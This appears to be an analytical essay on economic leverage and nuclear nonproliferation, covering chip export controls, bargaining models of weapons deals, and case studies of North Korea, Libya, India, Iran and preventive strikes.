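The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this use of economic networks "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article of that name. They argue that global trade, finance and communications tend to run through a few central hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can use it to watch others (the "panopticon effect") or cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks, disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure.

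The chip controls rely on a chokepoint, and China has one too. It refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in cars, missiles and many other machines. In April 2025, after steep American tariff increases, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Some foreign car factories soon ran short and had to stop production. When the United States allowed H20 chip sales to China to resume that summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the supply of magnets, as SemiAnalysis recounts.

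In autumn 2025, the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by listed ones, and China announced much wider controls on rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi met that October, each government suspended its new measure for a year.

Fear of retaliation can weaken enforcement even when no retaliation follows. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The administration published the remote-access rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Officials were reportedly preparing for a Chinese response (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026). The summit produced no new agreement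 on rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

### Using leverage now can mean less of it later

Suppose a country would lose 40 if its supplier cut it off, and could build a substitute for 12. It builds one if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, its expected loss is 4, so it keeps buying. If the supplier then cuts off someone else, the country may raise its estimate to 50 per cent. Its expected loss is now 20, so it builds the substitute, after which it would lose only 5 from a cut-off. If a forbidden weapon is worth 25 to this country, the supplier could have deterred it by threatening a loss of 40 but can't deter it by threatening a loss of 5.

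Japan's experience with rare earths shows how slowly a country can reduce its dependence on a supplier. In 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, Japanese importers reported that China had halted their shipments. Japan built up stocks, recycled more and helped finance an Australian producer. Over the next decade China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent, which reduced China's leverage but still left Japan dependent on it.

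A supplier can try to slow the search for substitutes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes the Diffusion Rule as partly an attempt to tie other countries to American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. But American allies and companies protested, and the rule gave governments in the lower tiers a reason to look for other suppliers.

A supplier has more reason to use its leverage early if that leverage will shrink anyway. If the country in the example were going to finish its substitute in three years whatever the supplier did, holding back would preserve no leverage beyond that date. Epoch expects Huawei to remain well behind Nvidia until at least 2030, but it also expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to narrow from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Treaty proposals that rely on chip controls therefore depend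 partly on how much of this leverage governments have already used up in ordinary rivalry.

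## Bargaining with a state that already has a programme

Export controls can give other governments time to offer a state something in return for stopping its programme. Both sides can gain from a deal, because the state gets trade, money or security without paying for a weapon, and the other governments don't have to face one.

Neither side can be sure how the other will behave later. A state that has collected its reward may start building again, and governments that have seen a programme dismantled may withhold further rewards or even attack. Both would be better off if they could rule this out in advance, but they face a commitment problem because no court can hold them to their promises.

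### How regular payments can hold a deal together

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) shows that a deal can last without a court to enforce it if the coalition pays the state in every period and stops as soon as the state starts building weapons.

Suppose a bomb would cost a state 18 to build and would let it extract an extra 4 a year from the coalition, starting next year. The state values a payoff at 90 per cent of what the same payoff would be worth a year earlier, so the extra 4 a year is worth 36 today, and building the bomb leaves it 18 better off.

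The coalition offers the state 2 a year for as long as it doesn't build. If the state waits a year to build, it gives up 4 next year, but delaying the expense of 18 is worth 2 to it, and next year's payment makes up the other 2. The stream of payments is worth 20 to the state, the same as taking one payment and then building, so any offer above 2 a year makes the state prefer not to build. At the same discount rate, the deal costs the coalition 20 and prevents a loss of 36.

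A single payment of 20 would fail, because the state could keep the money and still gain 18 by building.

| Cost of building | Net gain from building if there is no deal | Smallest yearly payment that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −4 | 0 |
| 27 | 9 | 1 |
| 18 | 18 | 2 |
| 9 | 27 | 3 |

The state holds back without being paid if the bomb is expensive enough or if it faces a credible threat of attack. If the coalition would lose 25 by attacking and 36 by letting the state build, it would rather attack, and the state, knowing this, doesn't build. If the coalition would lose 50 by attacking, it has to pay the state to hold back. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) points out that a state therefore gains most from its potential to build when building is affordable but unattractive. If a bomb is too cheap, the coalition may prefer to attack.

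Spaniel's *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (2019) notes that more than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have done so, and attributes the difference to agreements. This probably overstates the effect of agreements, since threats of sanctions, allies' protection and a lack of interest also kept many of these states from building weapons.

### What breaks the deal

The payment of 2 a year is enough only while the rest of the example stays the same.

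| What changes | Yearly payment needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| The state sees a 20% chance each year that payments will end for good | 2.5 |
| It sees a 50% chance | 4 |
| Progress in the programme cuts the remaining cost from 18 to 9 | 3 |
| A new threat makes the bomb worth 5 a year to the state | 3 |

If there is a 50 per cent chance that the coalition will cancel, the state wants as much each year as the bomb would bring it, and the coalition gains nothing by paying. An unreliable coalition therefore has to pay more for the same restraint, and can't secure it at all if it is very unreliable.

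Dismantling causes a different problem. Suppose the coalition insists that the state destroy enough equipment to raise the cost of building a bomb to 36. Building would then bring no gain, so the coalition would have no reason to keep paying. A state that foresees this will refuse to dismantle, or will finish the bomb while it still can. According to Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), which summarises a talk by Spaniel, this is one of two main reasons why states build weapons even though a mutually acceptable deal exists. The coalition can avoid the problem by paying for each step as the state completes it. A step that raises the cost of building from 18 to 27 cuts the gain from building from 18 to 9, so the state needs at least 9 in return.

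The model also assumes that nobody can build in secret, so a real deal needs inspection as well as payments.

*Cooperative Counterproliferation with Allies and Rivals*, a study of negotiations with South Korea and Iran, supports the idea of spreading rewards over time. It finds that promises of continuing cooperation worked better than one-time rewards. Allies could rely on their history of trust, while rivals had to prove their sincerity with costly signals. The study covers only two cases, and the Iran deal has since collapsed.

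### Waiting for a better offer

The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe are less hopeful. In their theory, the two sides can make a deal only if damaging conflict would follow without one. Bas and Coe expect deals when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. The threat of sanctions enforces an early deal, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. The late deal must be more generous because the state has more to give up.

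Suppose an early deal is worth 10 to a state and a late one 20. Continuing the programme costs 1, and the state thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of getting far enough to receive the late offer. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 20 − 1, or 11, so it rejects the early deal. If it put the chance at 50 per cent, waiting would be worth 9 and it would accept.

The coalition would like to rule out late offers, but the state has no reason to believe it, because once a bomb is close, a deal is better for the coalition than a war. Bas and Coe report that the history of deals over nuclear programmes supports their predictions. In their earlier model, if there is no deal, the opposing state watches the programme and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. It may then fail to notice a bomb until it is built, or start a war when no bomb was close.

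Rewards might also lead states that never wanted a weapon to start programmes. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2011) covers the case where the other side can't tell a "normal" state, which gains little from a bomb, from a "motivated" one. Suppose starting a visible programme costs a normal state 5. If the coalition pays 2 a year to any state with a programme, the normal state gains 15 by starting one. If it must first endure five years of sanctions costing 4 a year, it loses nearly 10.

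Real programmes have usually brought years of sanctions and isolation before any reward. This may be why few states imitated North Korea after its 1994 deal, although sanctions and the NPT probably explain much of that too.

### Four bargains compared

| Bargain | What the sides traded | What inspectors checked | Who defaulted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | A freeze on plutonium production for fuel oil and two power reactors | The freeze, but not hidden sites | Both sides | NPT exit in 2003, nuclear test in 2006 |
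| Libya, 2003 | Its nuclear, chemical and long-range missile programmes for an end to sanctions and isolation | Removal of nuclear equipment and destruction of declared chemical arms | Libya hid some chemical weapons, and its new partners later helped to overthrow its leader | Gaddafi's death in 2011 |
| India, 2008 | Inspection of 14 reactors for access to nuclear trade | Civil sites only | Neither side | A larger arsenal, and Pakistani demands for equal treatment |
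| Iran, 2015 | Limits on nuclear work for relief from sanctions | Declared nuclear sites, with access to others on request | The United States in 2018, then Iran from 2019 | Near-weapons-grade uranium, and renewed UN sanctions in 2025 |

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

In March 1993, after the IAEA asked for a special inspection, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded reactor fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs, and the United States considered air strikes.

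Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped work on two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two power reactors in North Korea, of a type less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The United States and North Korea also promised to move towards normal relations.

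Inspectors lived at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze. They had to wait until the reactor project was well advanced to investigate how much plutonium North Korea had made earlier, and they had no general right to search for hidden plants. When American officials became suspicious of an underground site at Kumchang-ri in 1998, they had to negotiate a separate visit, linked to food aid, and the visiting team found empty tunnels.

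Both sides fell short of their commitments. Republican critics of the deal won control of Congress within weeks of its signing, oil deliveries ran late, and the United States did little to ease sanctions until 2000. The consortium poured the first concrete for a reactor building only in August 2002. North Korea had meanwhile started a secret uranium enrichment programme with help from the Khan network. Miller, writing for CNAS, says this violated the spirit of the deal but came after Washington had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. The order of events doesn't show why North Korea started the programme, since a government that distrusted the United States from the start might have wanted a second route to a bomb anyway.

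American officials confronted North Korea over enrichment in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It argued that it needed to give only one day's notice because it had used up the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The freeze still achieved a good deal. It stopped plutonium production for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the NPT and the IAEA deserve credit for making North Korea's activities visible to governments that could respond. *North Korea Defied Theoretical Odds* (2018) stresses how easily domestic politics can upset such bargains and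 recommends offering inducements early.

### Libya gives up its programme

Libya approached Britain and the United States in March 2003, and in December announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The following month American aircraft flew nuclear equipment and documents to Tennessee. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

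American leaders credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. Vice President Dick Cheney often remarked that Libya announced the decision five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But Libya had offered to discuss its weapons in 1999, and sanctions had been hurting its economy for years. Libya also learned how much Western intelligence knew when the centrifuge shipment was seized in October 2003. It is difficult to say how much each of these mattered.

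Libya had little to trade because it owned centrifuge parts and a bomb design but had no working enrichment plant. It handed over most of its nuclear equipment within months, while its rewards arrived over several years, so it soon had little left to bargain with. Muammar Gaddafi later complained that the rewards were too small.

In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow him. They killed him that October. The new government then found chemical weapons he had never declared.

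### The exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group required full-scope safeguards, which largely kept its members from selling India reactors or fuel. President George W. Bush wanted closer ties with India, partly to balance China. After three years of negotiation, the group exempted India in September 2008.

India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent IAEA inspection, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and tighten its export controls. The deal accepted India's existing arsenal in return, and left the other eight reactors outside inspection.

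Supporters of nuclear trade with India argued that the country had broken no treaty, had a good record of not spreading nuclear technology, and was not going to disarm. Critics replied that NPT members had given up the bomb to obtain the trade India was now getting while keeping its weapons. They also warned that imported fuel would let India save its own scarce uranium for weapons.

India's arsenal has grown from an estimated 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 to 190, according to The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime*. Pakistan's grew from about 60 to 170 without an exemption, so the deal is unlikely to be the main cause of India's growth. The deal's damage to the rules is easier to trace, since Pakistan demanded a similar deal and China sold it more reactors despite objections from other suppliers.

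Neither side broke the agreement, perhaps because India had to give up so little. American companies gained less than they had hoped because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

### The Iran deal

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,000, shipped almost all of its enriched uranium abroad and limited further enrichment to a level suitable for power reactors. FAS's *Global Risk* explains that the aim was to keep Iran's breakout time at about one year for ten years. Iran received relief from nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed these steps.

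The deal protected the two sides unequally. If Iran cheated, any other participant could trigger snapback, which would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution to bring the sanctions back, but no member could use its veto to stop their return. Iran had no similar remedy if the United States stopped honouring the deal. Its main protection was the ability to expand its programme again, since it had kept some centrifuges running and put others in storage.

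President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Companies elsewhere mostly stopped trading with Iran for fear of American penalties, so Iran lost most of the deal's benefit even though the other governments stayed in. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then exceeded them step by step. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

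Spaniel's model predicts roughly this when concessions stop, except that Iran expanded its programme slowly and did not build a bomb. It may have feared an attack or hoped to negotiate a return to the deal.

In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, but most of the Security Council replied that Washington had given up that right by leaving the 2015 nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before the snapback power expired. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful.

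In *The Next North Korea?*, Krzyzaniak reports that a panel including an American who negotiated with North Korea in 1994 thought Iran might be more open to an agreement than North Korea had been. If so, the failure of the Iran deal had at least as much to do with whether Washington would keep it as with whether Iran would.

### Whether to worry more about broken promises or rewarded defiance

In the CNAS article, Miller warns that Washington has punished states that had already limited their programmes, citing Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran. Iraq dismantled its weapons after 1991 but remained under sanctions until the invasion of 2003. Miller recommends consulting Congress more closely before making a deal, delivering relief promptly, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons.

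In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise to withhold punishment less believable. Suppose a state would lose 6 by giving up its programme and 10 under sanctions. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that the sanctions will continue even if it concedes, its expected loss from conceding is 8, which is less than 10, so it concedes. The coalition then passes a law that raises the loss from sanctions to 14 but makes them harder to lift, so the chance that they will continue rises to 60 per cent. The expected loss from conceding is now 14.4, which is more than 14, so the state keeps its programme despite the tougher sanctions.

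Pauly cites counts that put the success rate of American threats between 18 and 31 per cent, and gives three reasons why targets fear punishment after conceding. They may face several demands at once, they may face several governments that can each punish them, or they may reveal something that invites new threats. Iraq faced several demands in 1997, when Secretary of State Albright said that disarmament alone should not end the sanctions. Pauly suggests separating the demands, controlling allies and officials who might spoil a deal, and telling the target what the coalition already knows. The seizure of the shipment bound for Libya showed the Libyan government what the coalition knew, perhaps by accident.

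Pauly also finds about thirteen times as many threats as assurances in American national security strategies since 1987. This is weak evidence about negotiations, because governments can give assurances in private.

The opposing argument is that concessions encourage governments to defy the rules. North Korea received oil after threatening to leave the NPT, and India won nuclear trade without disarming. HCSS (2025) argues that the present system "rewards proliferators and imperils adherents", citing Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran. When Ukraine disarmed, Russia and other states promised to respect its borders, but Russia later invaded it.

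When a state already has a programme, the coalition's broken promises are a better documented problem than the danger of rewarding defiance. The coalition defaulted or fell behind on its commitments in both the North Korean and Iranian cases, and each state then expanded its programme. Rewarding defiance is also a real danger, and Bas and Coe's late deals show how it could arise, but there is much weaker evidence that the rewards led other states to start programmes. Cancelling an overgenerous deal is a poor way to correct it, because the next deal will then require larger concessions.

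### What Libya taught other governments

North Korea and Iran have both said publicly that Libya was a warning. In March 2011, while NATO aircraft were bombing Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that disarming Libya had been a way to prepare it for invasion. The same month, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. North Korean state media cited Libya and Iraq as warnings after a nuclear test in 2016.

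These statements are evidence of what the governments wanted others to believe, but they don't establish that Libya changed anyone's decision. North Korea had already tested two bombs by 2011, so Gaddafi's fall can't explain why it built them, though his fall may have hardened its refusal to give them up. Syria agreed to surrender its chemical weapons two years after Gaddafi's death, and Iran signed its nuclear deal two years after that. Syria secretly kept some of its weapons, and Iran insisted on keeping its centrifuges. Both choices are consistent with having learned from Libya not to disarm completely, but each government had other reasons for them.

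When the American national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed a "Libya model" for disarming North Korea in 2018, a North Korean official called it absurd to compare a nuclear-armed state with one that had barely begun developing nuclear weapons.

Keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi. Libya would have needed to finish a bomb within eight years, under sanctions and with Western intelligence watching its suppliers. If it had managed that, NATO would probably have been more cautious, but a half-built programme might have given outsiders another reason to attack.

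*Reading North Korea and Iran* (Squassoni and Knox, 2021) collects essays with a range of views on how each country interprets American policy towards the other, and does not claim to settle the question. *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* (Narang and Vaddi, 2025) considers what aspiring nuclear powers may have learned from the attacks on Iran, and argues that American policy can still discourage them. Both works mostly infer what governments have learned, because the deliberations that would confirm it are rarely public.

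### North Korea's weapons and position in late 2026

*Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man* (Croucher, 2026) cites an estimate by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, that North Korea has about 60 warheads and material for at least 30 more. President Trump put the number of warheads at 57 in August. South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, replied that the usual estimate was 80 to 120 (CNA, *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads*, 2026). He later said that estimate came from a private research institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026).

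North Korea is still expanding its production. In June it showed parts of an enrichment site that outside experts took to be another plant at Yongbyon, according to *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) reported in December that satellite images also show a large new building going up beside the main reactor there.

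North Korea publicly rules out disarmament. In September, Foreign Minister Choe Son Hui said the country was "unchanged in its will to keep nuclear weapons forever" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan*). In October, its foreign ministry said that sanctions would "never work" (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*). In late November, days after ignoring an offer from Trump to meet, Kim Jong Un toured nuclear facilities and called for more weapons (PBS News, 2026, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*). Kim also denied seeking "recognition" from anyone (Zwirko, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone*). He then made a state visit to China, one of North Korea's two great-power patrons.

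Some form of arms control with North Korea may still be possible. Panda (2026), in *What Kim Jong Un’s latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*, suggests that Kim may have been signalling what kind of arms control talks he would accept. Croucher argues that Washington should try to limit the arsenal rather than eliminate it.

The numerical example helps explain why limits would be easier to buy. A state that has already spent 18 on a bomb would want at least 4 a year to give it up for good, twice what it would have taken to stop it from building one. Under a cap on production, it would keep the weapons it has and forgo only additional ones, which are probably worth less to it. The two sides also wouldn't have to agree on how many warheads exist today. However, inspectors would need access to the reactors and enrichment plants, including any that North Korea hasn't disclosed.

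## Threatening or using force against a programme

When bargaining fails, governments may threaten to attack a weapons programme, or attack it. A preventive attack is meant to stop a weapon from being built. It is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the war causes.

Suppose a finished bomb would do a rival 50 units of harm, and a war that reliably prevented the bomb would do the rival 20. The rival gains by attacking once it thinks the bomb is more than 40 per cent likely. If the bomb would do 2,000 units of harm, that threshold would fall to 1 per cent. If it would do only 15, the war would not be justified even if the bomb were certain.

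### How uncertainty leads to war

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) show that peace should prevail when everyone can see what a state is building. A state that knows it will be attacked as soon as it starts a programme has no reason to pay for one, so the threat alone deters it. But if a programme can stay hidden, the state may hope to finish before anyone notices. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without proof that a programme exists.

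Debs and Monteiro use this to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 but did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. American officials expected to defeat Iraq easily, and thought an Iraqi bomb would end any chance of overthrowing Saddam Hussein. After the attacks of September 2001, they also feared that he might give a bomb to terrorists, and had less faith that their intelligence agencies would warn them in time. North Korea could do enormous damage with its conventional weapons, and the United States had few good military options against it even before it had a bomb, so a war would have done more damage and achieved less.

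The political scientist David Lake considers this too generous to both governments. By Debs and Monteiro's account, he argues that uncertainty and unreliable promises exist everywhere, so they can't explain why the war happened in Iraq. He blames self-delusion, saying that Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes and Saddam misjudged American resolve. Debs and Monteiro reply that uncertainty is worse in some cases than in others, but they admit that their theory can't explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so dangerous. That is a large gap, because this judgement determines whether a government goes to war on a 40 per cent suspicion or a 1 per cent one.

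Their account of North Korea is also hard to reconcile with the wider record. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. They found that fear of retaliation did not deter states from attacking. States attacked when they thought the other side might use a bomb or behave aggressively in other ways. However, most of the attacks came during ongoing wars, when the attacker had less to lose from retaliation.

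### Waiting for a programme to become dangerous

A rival can also wait to use force until a bomb seems imminent, as in Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016).

Suppose a programme must complete two stages to produce a bomb. Each year it has a 30 per cent chance of completing the first stage and, after that, a 10 per cent chance each year of completing the second. Everyone would notice a bomb, but the rival gets no other information about the programme's progress. The rival will attack once it is 70 per cent sure that the programme has reached the second stage.

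| Years without news | Chance the programme is in the second stage, if no bomb has appeared | Chance a bomb has already appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 49% | 3% |
| 3 | 63% | 8% |
| 4 | 72% | 14% |

When the rival attacks after four years, there is a 28 per cent chance that the programme is still in its first stage and the rival could safely have waited. Bas and Coe call such wars "mistaken", although the decision was reasonable given what the rival knew. There was a 14 per cent chance that the state would get its bomb before the attack. A reliable report that the programme was still in its first stage would have ended the crisis and reset the rival's suspicion to zero.

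Suspicion can level off. If the second stage were easier, with a 50 per cent chance of success each year, the first figure would never pass 60 per cent, because a programme that had reached the second stage would probably already have produced a bomb.

The outcome of these disputes therefore depends a good deal on luck. Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress, and what intelligence agencies believe about it, explain how most of them went. They also warn that delaying a programme or monitoring it better can encourage proliferation. For example, attacking a slower programme is less urgent, which can weaken the threat that would have enforced a deal.

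### What a three-year delay is worth

Air strikes usually delay a weapon without ruling it out, and they may change how badly the target wants one. Suppose a bomb would do the attacker 10 units of harm a year for as long as it exists, and the attacker discounts future harm by 10 per cent a year. The target is 40 per cent likely to build a bomb, which would take it four years, and a strike would add three years to that.

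| | Chance that the target builds | Years until the bomb | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 40% | 4 | 26 |
| Strike, target no more determined | 40% | 7 | 19 |
| Strike, target somewhat more determined | 55% | 7 | 26 |
| Strike, target much more determined | 80% | 7 | 38 |

If the strike raises the chance of a bomb above 55 per cent, the attacker would have been better off doing nothing, even if the strike did it no direct harm. If the strike does the attacker 5 units of direct harm, the limit falls to 44 per cent.

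If the target was certain to build anyway, a strike can't make it more determined, and the delay saves 18. Force therefore makes more sense against a government that has already decided to build than against one that is keeping its options open, though outsiders often can't tell which kind they are dealing with.

The attacker could also strike again every three years. Each strike would cost 5, and an endless series would cost about 18 and prevent harm of 26. But the attacker would have to find the programme every time, and the first strike would have given the target a strong reason to hide it.

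### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

Accepting inspection has not always protected a state from attack. Many of the programmes covered in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards, including Iraq's. In June 1981 Israel, itself a nuclear-armed holdout, bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

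*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) used new Iraqi sources to reassess Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. It found that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, which it had not had before, but also forced it onto a slower, more difficult technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for International Security, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, concludes that Iraq wanted the reactor for the experience, which would have been useful if Iraq later acquired a better one that nobody inspected.

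Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Whether it would have had one without the raid depends on whether Saddam would have started a weapons programme anyway, and nobody knows. The 1991 Gulf War stopped the programme that he did start.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials later said it was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared the site, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor. A few years later, Islamic State controlled much of the surrounding area.

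Syria's is the more successful case, but it is hard to say how much the bombing contributed, because the civil war that broke out in 2011 would have disrupted a reactor project anyway. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) identifies two advantages that Israel had in both raids: each target was in one place, and each country depended on foreign suppliers. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after 1981.

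Braut-Hegghammer expects the effect of an attack to depend on how far the programme has advanced. A state with little equipment may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state that can already produce its own bomb material can rebuild sooner, and its officials and scientists have a stake in rebuilding, so an attack may speed up the programme. Syria fits this argument, but two raids are too few to test it.

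### Syria's chemical weapons

Threatening force can achieve things that bombing can't. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. President Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", prepared air strikes. Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress to approve the strikes, which it looked unlikely to do. Russia, Syria's ally, then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and within days the United States and Russia agreed on a plan.

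Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, during a civil war. Air strikes could not have eliminated the stockpile. Bombs might have missed the chemicals or released them, and American planners had been considering strikes to punish Syria and deter further attacks.

The threat worked even though many doubted that Obama would carry it out. The demand was limited, since President Bashar al-Assad could comply and stay in power. Russia could pressure Syria and had an interest in protecting it. The United States could drop its request to Congress, which was an easy way to show that it would not attack if Syria complied.

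But the threat secured only the weapons that Syria declared. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly. Its forces later used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, as a weapon, and dropped sarin again in 2017. The United States responded with missile strikes that year, and again with Britain and France in 2018. After Assad fell in December 2024, the chemical weapons inspectorate estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme, compared with the 27 that Syria had declared.

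Syria gave up the weapons that others could see and kept some of those it thought it could hide, as Debs and Monteiro's theory would predict. The agreement was still worth having because it removed most of a very large stockpile.

### The attacks on Iran and the position in November 2026

Iran's nuclear programme was larger and more advanced than Iraq's or Syria's had been. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on it was unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. They also doubted an attack would work, since Iran had spread out its plants, might have secret ones, and could rebuild without much foreign help. By the end of 2024 Israel and Iran had exchanged direct fire twice.

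Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Early American estimates of how far the strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months, in a leaked intelligence assessment, to about two years, from the Pentagon.

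The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, and struck command posts, air defences, missile and drone launch sites and airfields, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

In November 2026 IAEA inspectors still had no access to the sites bombed in June 2025 and could not verify what had happened to Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Under its own guidelines the agency should check such material every month, but it had not done so for about 17 months.

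The IAEA says it also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether the plant contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

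Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. It said full inspections would resume once conditions allowed. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

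Iran may be refusing because it fears that inspectors' findings would help an attacker choose targets, or because it is hiding the uranium, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it intends.

### Whether the strikes on Iran succeeded

The strikes physically damaged Iran's programme, but they also left other governments knowing much less about it. The damage and the loss of knowledge both affect the response window. The following figures are invented.

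| | Months Iran needs to build a bomb | Months before others notice | Months left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strikes | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After the strikes, without inspectors | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| After the strikes, with inspectors | 18 | 1 | 17 |

In this example, the strikes triple the time Iran needs but leave other governments less time to act, unless inspectors return. Intelligence agencies might notice a secret project much sooner than the example assumes, and then the strikes would have helped even without inspectors.

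The case that the strikes succeeded is that Iran had been producing uranium close to weapons grade, and the strikes wrecked its known means of producing more. To make a weapon from its existing stock, Iran would have to recover the uranium, enrich it further and build the weapon while hostile intelligence agencies watched. No public evidence shows that it has tried. The strikes may also have convinced its leaders that another attempt would bring another attack.

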